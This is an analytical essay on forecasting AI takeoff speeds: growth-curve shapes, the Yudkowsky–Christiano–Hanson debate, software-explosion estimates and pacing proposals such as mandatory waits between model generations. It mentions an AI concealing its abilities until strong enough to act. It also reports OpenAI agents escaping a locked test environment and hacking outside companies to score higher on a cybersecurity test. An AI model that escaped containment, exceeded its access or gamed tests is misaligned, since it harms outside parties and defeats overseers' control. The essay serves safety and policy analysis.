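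Yet the forecasts soon separate, as they did for Moravec's curves, which started only 5% apart. Two years after the data end, the exponential has risen about 48-fold and the curve that diverges in year seven has risen about 240-fold. The data are more useful for ruling out early dates. If t* were a year away, the doubling time would already have fallen from eight months to two, and a careful analyst could probably detect that.

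Three more years of data would settle the matter in principle, because the doubling time on the seven-year curve would by then have fallen to 62 days, which is easy to distinguish from 131. But a horizon that started at 12 hours would have grown to about 107,000 hours, or some fifty years of full-time work, and METR could not time anyone on tasks that long.

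## Which trajectories do forecasters find plausible?

Several curves fit the data, so forecasters choose between them mainly by reasoning about how AI would change research. Hardly any expect a quantity to reach infinity. They disagree about whether growth will speed up gradually, jump to a much higher rate or stay near its present pace, and therefore about how much warning people would get.

### Would self-improvement fizzle or explode?

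In a 2008 blog post, "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving itself should either run out of improvements quickly or improve explosively. He argued that smooth progress between these extremes would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

In the growth equation, the growth rate varies as A^(r − 1), where r is the returns exponent. Over a thousandfold improvement in A, growth becomes 32 times as fast if r is 1.5 and 1/32 as fast if r is 0.5. The growth rate stays within a factor of two of its starting value only if r is between 0.9 and 1.1.

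Technology grew steadily through the twentieth century, but human brains stayed the same. In a 2013 paper quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think a million times as fast as people and get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He saw no reason they would still need 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip.

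However, growth can stay smooth without fine tuning if some of it comes from outside the feedback loop. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another 6%, which brings another 3.6%, and so on, for a total of 25%. Each improvement is 60% as large as the one before. If a growing supply of chips keeps starting new rounds, progress settles at 2.5 times the pace that the chips alone would produce. Feedback of 30% would give 1.4 times the pace and feedback of 90% would give ten times, and growth stays steady at any strength below 100%.

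Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the outside inputs stop growing, or if AI takes over so much of the research that the feedback passes 100%. Most recent models are built to estimate the second possibility.

### A gradual rise or a jump?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a continuous rise. In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years. His main reason is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly weaker one that is already very useful. Chess programs, ships and computers all improved gradually. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

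A diverging curve can fit Christiano's forecast, even though people call it a slow takeoff. His test is whether a four-year doubling ends by the time the first one-year doubling starts. On a simple hyperbola that diverges at t*, the four-year doubling starts eight years before t* and ends four years before it, and the first one-year doubling starts two years later. Starting from today's slow growth, any curve that follows the growth equation passes the test if its exponent is above 1 and no higher than 3.

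Yudkowsky rejects the forecast, partly because he expects the economy to react too slowly. Governments can take years to approve self-driving cars, but an AI could destroy the world without their approval. An AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. He also doubts that ability rises smoothly. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships.

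Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes to their brains could still produce large improvements in those abilities. AI companies constantly look for such improvements and would make each one as soon as they found it. This answers the chimpanzee example well, but companies may still discover by accident a large improvement that nobody knew how to look for.

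Events so far partly support both men. AI that is moderately good at improving AI has arrived before AI that is excellent at it, as Christiano expected. But the moderately good AI has had little effect on economic output, so a four-year doubling of output may be a poor warning sign even if AI improves smoothly.

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected the AI revolution to resemble the spread of farming or industry. Such a revolution could still be fast. In his paper on growth modes, he tentatively suggested that within a century the economy might enter a new mode in which output doubles in days rather than years. He expected the first human-like AIs to be uploads, meaning computer emulations of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. This counts against Hanson's mechanism, but other cheap artificial workers could affect growth in much the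 same way.

Hanson's curve never diverges, but it could give less warning than Christiano's. Suppose the present economy doubles every 15 years and a new one grows alongside it, doubling every month. A year before the new economy matches the old one, it is about 1/4,000 as large. Total output would complete its first four-year doubling only two weeks before its first one-year doubling.

### Could better software be enough?

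Building chip factories takes years, while a company can deploy better software almost at once. Much recent work is therefore about whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI can do all AI research, better software could speed up further research enough to overcome diminishing returns.

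Growth speeds up if λ, the payoff from extra research effort, exceeds β, the rate at which improvements get harder. Papers on the subject use r for the ratio λ/β, which differs from the returns exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether growth speeds up, but they aren't interchangeable for calculating how quickly.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. The central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, and only the third excludes a fizzle.

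Using average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues then calculate that after full automation, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly as long as one takes now, progress would reach ten times its present pace after about 17 months. If nothing interrupted the doublings, software efficiency would become infinite two months later.

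The calculation depends on λ itself as well as on the ratio. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, so an average of 1.40 is surprisingly high. If λ were 0.7 and the ratio stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take 32 months. Software would also have to become about 130,000 times as efficient by then, instead of 370 times, so progress would be more likely to hit a ceiling first.

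The ratio may be too high as well. Companies' computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, and some software ideas help mainly at large scale, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on having more chips. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and they don't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher achieves what any number of mediocre ones could not.

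Sceptics expect bottlenecks to keep progress near its present pace, and in AI research the most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. Eth and Davidson answered that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. But those algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so an experiment that has to keep up with those models needs as much computing power as before. The disagreement depends mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale, and Chan and colleagues found the evidence mixed.

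Two other sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades because organisations change slowly. Their argument is stronger for the whole economy than for AI research, since AI companies use their own systems long before most other organisations do.

Eth and Davidson asked whether a software explosion could happen. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which also accounts for the initial boost from automation and the distance to the limits of software. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. Both estimates are for near-vertical growth that ends at a ceiling.

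Davidson's earlier model for Open Philanthropy, from 2023, included growing investment in chips. It gave a median of three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. That takeoff is continuous, but three years is little time for most legislatures to respond.

### AI 2027 and the models that replaced it

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon until AI could replace a leading company's programmers. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took less time than the last, so the horizon became infinite on a finite date.

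A physicist who blogs as titotal objected that this shape had little evidence behind it and made the forecast almost independent of how capable AI was at the start. The table illustrates the second point for a target horizon of 10,000 hours. The first doubling takes five months, and later doublings either take just as long or each take 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
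|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 66 months | 38 months |
| 1 minute | 96 months | 43 months |
| 1 second | 126 months | 46 months |

Starting from one second instead of one hour delays the exponential by five years but the diverging curve by less than nine months. The authors' main argument for the diverging curve is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. That may be true, but it does not determine when this will happen or how the horizon will grow in the meantime.

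In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which, with median settings, moves the date for superhuman coding from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model mistakenly ignored diminishing returns and had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-ups. Another year comes from including the computing power that experiments need. The AI Futures Project says these corrections changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

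The new model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without human help. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so an explosion would slow down unless companies added chips. But doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as explosive as the old model.

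Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about how quickly AI acquires research taste. The authors estimated this speed from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills, and they describe many of the model's settings as intuitive guesses. Allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of automated coding and a 60% chance within three years.

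Very large gains may not require the most explosive assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not rely on superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035.

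AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has since moved its forecast dates earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update relied less on the time horizon because people disagreed strongly about whether the horizon's growth was super-exponential, and the choice greatly changed the forecast.

The authors now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it, the excess over their normal speed is 1. The method assumes that this excess doubles at regular intervals until programmers are about 20 times as fast, the point at which Kokotajlo estimates AI could do all the coding. The table shows how long that would take.

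| Present speed-up | Excess doubles every 5 months | Excess doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 44 months | 31 months |
| 2 times | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 times | 13 months | 9 months |

Kokotajlo's own estimates are a twofold speed-up and a doubling time of five months. He treats a speed-up of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The dates in the table differ by up to three years, even though every row assumes an exponential.

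Extrapolations of revenue, coding speed and the time horizon give similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the settings for all three. The update also accounts for the time needed to train a new model before software improvements take effect. This delay is part of Ord's generation time, and including it makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

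### How much does AI speed up AI research?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. It assumes that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

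Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that the present effect is about 9% per point. This is roughly 60% of the threshold, as in the example of repeated improvements above. Feedback this strong would make progress about 2.5 times as fast in the long run without causing an explosion. METR's finding that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with this, although it covers only one company.

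The 9% is very uncertain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about four times. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster. A later METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

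Even an accurate figure for the speedup in coding would overstate the speedup in research. If researchers spend 40% of their time on coding, making coding four times as fast speeds up their work overall by only 43%. The amount of code is a poor guide to research speed for a similar reason. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean its research became eight times as fast.

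But AI's share of the work is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its systems completed 1% of research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run coding AI grew 100-fold in six months. If this has made total research effort grow faster than the assumed tripling, each unit of effort brings less progress than assumed, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

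Progress could also accelerate on a narrow range of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might get better and better at problems with quick automatic checks, such as making code run faster, while its value to the wider economy grew no faster than before. They define an "intelligence explosion" as AI capabilities reaching infinity in finite time, which is stricter than Chan and colleagues' requirement that years of progress fit into months or less. A forecaster could therefore consistently expect an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by the stricter one.

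### What do other experts expect?

AI academics have given later dates than the people who build these models. In a 2023 survey cited by AI Futures Project, their median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The answers also depended heavily on whether respondents had to estimate the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

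Forecasts on prediction sites were earlier. At the end of 2025, a combined forecast from two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, gave an even chance that AI able to do almost everything would arrive by 2030. Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast is for coding alone, so it is not directly comparable with any of these dates.

A median date is also weak evidence about the shape of the curve. An academic who expects steady progress until 2047 would give the same answer as one who expects slow progress until 2046 followed by an explosion.

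### Which observations would separate the forecasts?

| Trajectory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual acceleration (Christiano) | World output grows by 10% a year, then 20%, while people still do much of the research | AI far surpasses people while output still grows by 3% a year |
| Sudden explosion (Yudkowsky) | Research speeds up enormously after a modest change in design, with no extra chips | AI does nearly all the research for years and progress is only a few times faster |
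| New growth mode (Hanson) | Growth jumps and then settles at a much higher rate | The growth rate keeps climbing |
| Steady growth (sceptics) | Far more AI labour brings little extra progress on the same chips | Doublings keep getting shorter although staff and chips stay the same |

Several of these signs would come too late to be much use as warnings. Output would probably lag behind AI, and by the time growth had settled into a new mode, the transition would be over. Researchers could test only the sceptics' row now, because it concerns what happens inside AI companies before any explosion.

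Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare the teams' progress. If extra labour helped only the teams that also received extra computing power, experiments would be the bottleneck and a software-only explosion would be unlikely. Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers, but companies could use AI labour instead. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

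## How fast must change be before its shape stops mattering?

Technology can start changing too fast for people to keep up even if the shape of its curve stays the same. At the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord supposes that AI would follow some curve A(t) if humans did all the research, and that help from AI makes the same progress happen ten times as fast. The curve becomes A(10t), and each year brings a decade of progress. In the growth equation, this multiplies k by ten but doesn't change the returns exponent. An exponential that doubled every 129 days, as METR's time horizon has since 2023, would double every 13 days but still be an exponential. A hyperbola that would have diverged in 40 years would diverge in four.

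Ord thinks such a speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. One is that society would lose the chance to learn from AI systems of intermediate ability. Suppose a company releases a model every six months while the horizon doubles every 129 days. Each model's horizon is then about 2.7 times as long as the last one's. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about 18,000 times as long. To keep to the original 2.7-fold jumps, the company would have to release a model every 18 days, and everyone who tests or regulates its models would have to finish within that time.

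METR measured a much smaller speed-up at Anthropic, about twofold. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Decisions that cannot be hurried

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows around 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

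This version of the story is misleading because it speeds up politics along with technology, and faster research would not shorten a diplomatic crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves point out that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. Problems arise because some things don't speed up, such as human thought, conversation and the fixed schedules of many institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

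In the second version, a crisis still gets 13 days of attention, but technology advances by 130 days' worth. Advice about what an adversary can do goes out of date ten times as fast, and new problems arrive ten times as often. A legislature that can deal with three major questions about technology a year keeps pace when two come up, but when 20 come up, it has a backlog of 17 after one year and 34 after two. Giving each question less time would reduce the backlog, but with the drawback Kennedy described.

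### Growth during a fixed delay

An exponential grows by a factor of 2^n during a delay of n doubling times. The table gives this factor for a 13-day crisis, a 60-day safety test and a law that takes two years to pass.

| Delay | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 129 days | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Two years | 11 | 50 | 17 million |

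Testers who spend 60 days on a model can still say something useful about whichever model leads when they finish, unless the doubling time is very short. Legislators who take two years to pass a law are much worse off. If the technology doubles monthly, they will have written the law for technology one seventeen-millionth as advanced as what exists when it passes.

Suppose a rule or a test result stays useful until the technology has grown tenfold since work on it began. An exponential takes 3.3 doubling times to grow that much. A hyperbola with the same initial growth rate takes only 1.3 of those doubling times, because its growth rate rises along the way. The shape of the curve therefore matters only if the work takes between 1.3 and 3.3 doubling times. Faster work is ready in time on either curve, and slower work is late on both.

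| Time needed to respond | Ready on both curves if the doubling time is | Depends on the shape | Late on both curves if the doubling time is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | over 46 days | 18 to 46 days | under 18 days |
| Two years | over 18 months | 7 to 18 months | under 7 months |

At the time horizon's recent doubling time of 129 days, a test that takes 60 days would be ready in time on both curves, while a law that takes two years would be late on both. Proving that the horizon follows a hyperbola would change neither result. After Ord's tenfold speed-up, even the test would be late on both curves.

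The tenfold margin is arbitrary, and the time horizon does not measure danger. A law that requires companies to test whatever they build will stay useful longer than one that lists particular abilities. With a thousandfold margin, a law that takes two years to make would still be ready in time if growth were exponential and doubled every 129 days. It would not be ready in time if growth were hyperbolic with the same starting rate, because the curve would diverge after about six months. Legislators can therefore make the shape matter again by writing rules that last longer.

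The calculation also covers only one response. Suppose a technology now has a doubling time of three years, each tenfold rise requires a new law, and each law takes two years. The first law is ready in time on both curves. On the exponential, legislators then have ten years before they need the second. On the hyperbola, the first tenfold rise takes 3.9 years and the next takes less than five months. In this case, the shape determines how many times institutions can respond before they fall behind.

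### An attack that is not yet practical

Encryption standards have to stay secure through decades of progress, so faster discovery threatens them even if no attack works today. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough to lead to an emergency review group.

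The pace of progress determines how long such an attack stays impractical. Suppose it needs a million times as much computing power as anyone can afford. If that gap halves every year, the attack becomes practical after about 20 years. If it halves every month, the attack becomes practical after about 20 months, and a replacement standard that took two years would arrive four months late. Even a replacement that arrived in time would not protect messages encrypted under the old standard, which an attacker can copy now and decrypt later.

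### Does AI speed up the response as well?

If AI speeds up the response as much as the technology, the technology grows by the same factor during the delay as before. How closely the response can keep pace depends on how much of it machines can do. Suppose 50 days of a 60-day safety test are spent running experiments, and people spend the other ten judging the results. Running the experiments ten times faster cuts the test to 15 days. If legislators spend two months of a two-year process on research and drafting, speeding up that work tenfold still leaves more than 22 months. For a technology that doubles every month, the shorter test reduces growth during the delay from fourfold to 1.4-fold, while the shorter legislative process only reduces it from 17 million-fold to about 5 million-fold.

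MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly with decisions, but think that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how fast decisions are made. They also warn against leaving every problem to future AI, because some problems will arrive before there is AI that people can trust to handle them, and some agreements, such as those about sharing power, are feasible only in advance. They recommend building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice now, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI. These recommendations are sound but limited, because legislators who receive excellent advice within an hour still have to persuade a majority to act on it.

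People may also have more time because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. If the technology doubled every seven months and every organisation took two years to adopt a new system, the AI in ordinary use would trail the frontier by a factor of 11. But a constant lag delays growth without slowing it, so once the first systems arrived, the AI in use would also double every seven months. Slow adoption by most organisations also gives little protection against the few that move quickly, such as attackers and the AI companies themselves.

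### Building a brake in advance

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against each new level of ability.

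A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 names. OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying that acceleration might someday become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

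The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. That makes sense if this ability takes time to build. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a blog post about the letter, argues that companies and governments that haven't prepared will be too late to coordinate, or will have to do so by much worse means. If an international agreement takes two years to negotiate, governments that wait to start until AI is doubling every month will be too late.

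### A wait between generations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for companies to slow AI down now, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on self-improvement, and broader pacing. Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

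A waiting period would limit self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei calls an experiment.

The wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time one pass around the feedback loop takes. If the wait applies to every loop, it rules out divergence. The next table shows how much longer each generation would take if no progress happened during the wait.

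| Generation time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 8% longer | 49% longer |
| One month | 47% longer | 4 times as long |
| One week | 3 times as long | 14 times as long |

A minimum wait between AI generations would barely slow development while generations take months, and would slow it most when they take days, which is when institutions would need the delay most. But a short wait still allows very rapid progress. A 14-day minimum allows up to 26 generations a year, and if each improved AI by 50%, the total gain could reach 38,000-fold. A 90-day minimum allows four generations and about a fivefold gain. Either wait would prevent infinite growth in a finite time, but only the longer one would keep a two-year law from becoming hopelessly out of date.

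The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because researchers and older models could keep working during the wait. Companies might also improve their models in small steps, with no model "significantly" more capable than the last. Lorica asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement. Amodei recognises that this is hard to define, since AI has helped for years with mundane work such as writing code to filter data. He offers the waiting period as a way to distinguish that work from AI that builds its successors alone.

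### Too short, unnecessary or unfair?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. If AI needs six more generations to escape Anthropic's control, one wait per generation adds only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally, and that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do.

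On the same assumptions, the legal version would add 12 to 18 months. If the six generations would otherwise take six weeks, adding even 84 days would triple the time. But Häggström is right that this would not be enough for a legislature, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it.

Anthropic waits less than it recommends because of competition. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that this is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At its recent rate, the time horizon grows by about 25% in six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more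 than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But if Anthropic alone waited 90 days after every model, it could lose most of a lead in one generation.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has criticized the plan from the opposite direction. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Companies can slow down without permission, as Anthropic's delays show, but they want assurance that their rivals will slow down too, which none of them can provide alone.

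Sacks later objected that the plan amounts to "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while startups can't. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The objection has some force against compulsory audits and risk assessments. It has less against the waiting period, because that would apply only to models that significantly advance the frontier, and few startups train such models.

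VandeHei and Allen also report that OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence before companies prove that their safeguards work. This would limit the level of technology instead of its growth rate. The limit would hold however fast AI improved, because development would stop at each threshold until the evidence was ready. But someone would have to measure the level, which is harder than counting 90 days.

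Congress has adopted none of these proposals. Amodei's second essay came 79 days after his first, with no new law in between. At its recent rate, the time horizon grows by about half in 79 days.

### Reporting the generation time

Ord's suggestion that AI companies report their generation times would show regulators whether their procedures were still fast enough, though it would not slow anything. He is particularly interested in how long each generation takes in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, and in later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If that time fell to a month, a company could be two generations further on by the end of a 60-day test, and more than two by the end of an eleven-week assessment like METR's at Anthropic.

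Companies may resist publishing such figures. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the information could help other developers move faster, and a generation time might well count as the same sort of secret. Companies could instead report the figures confidentially to a government agency, which could then lengthen the wait when generations became shorter than the tests.
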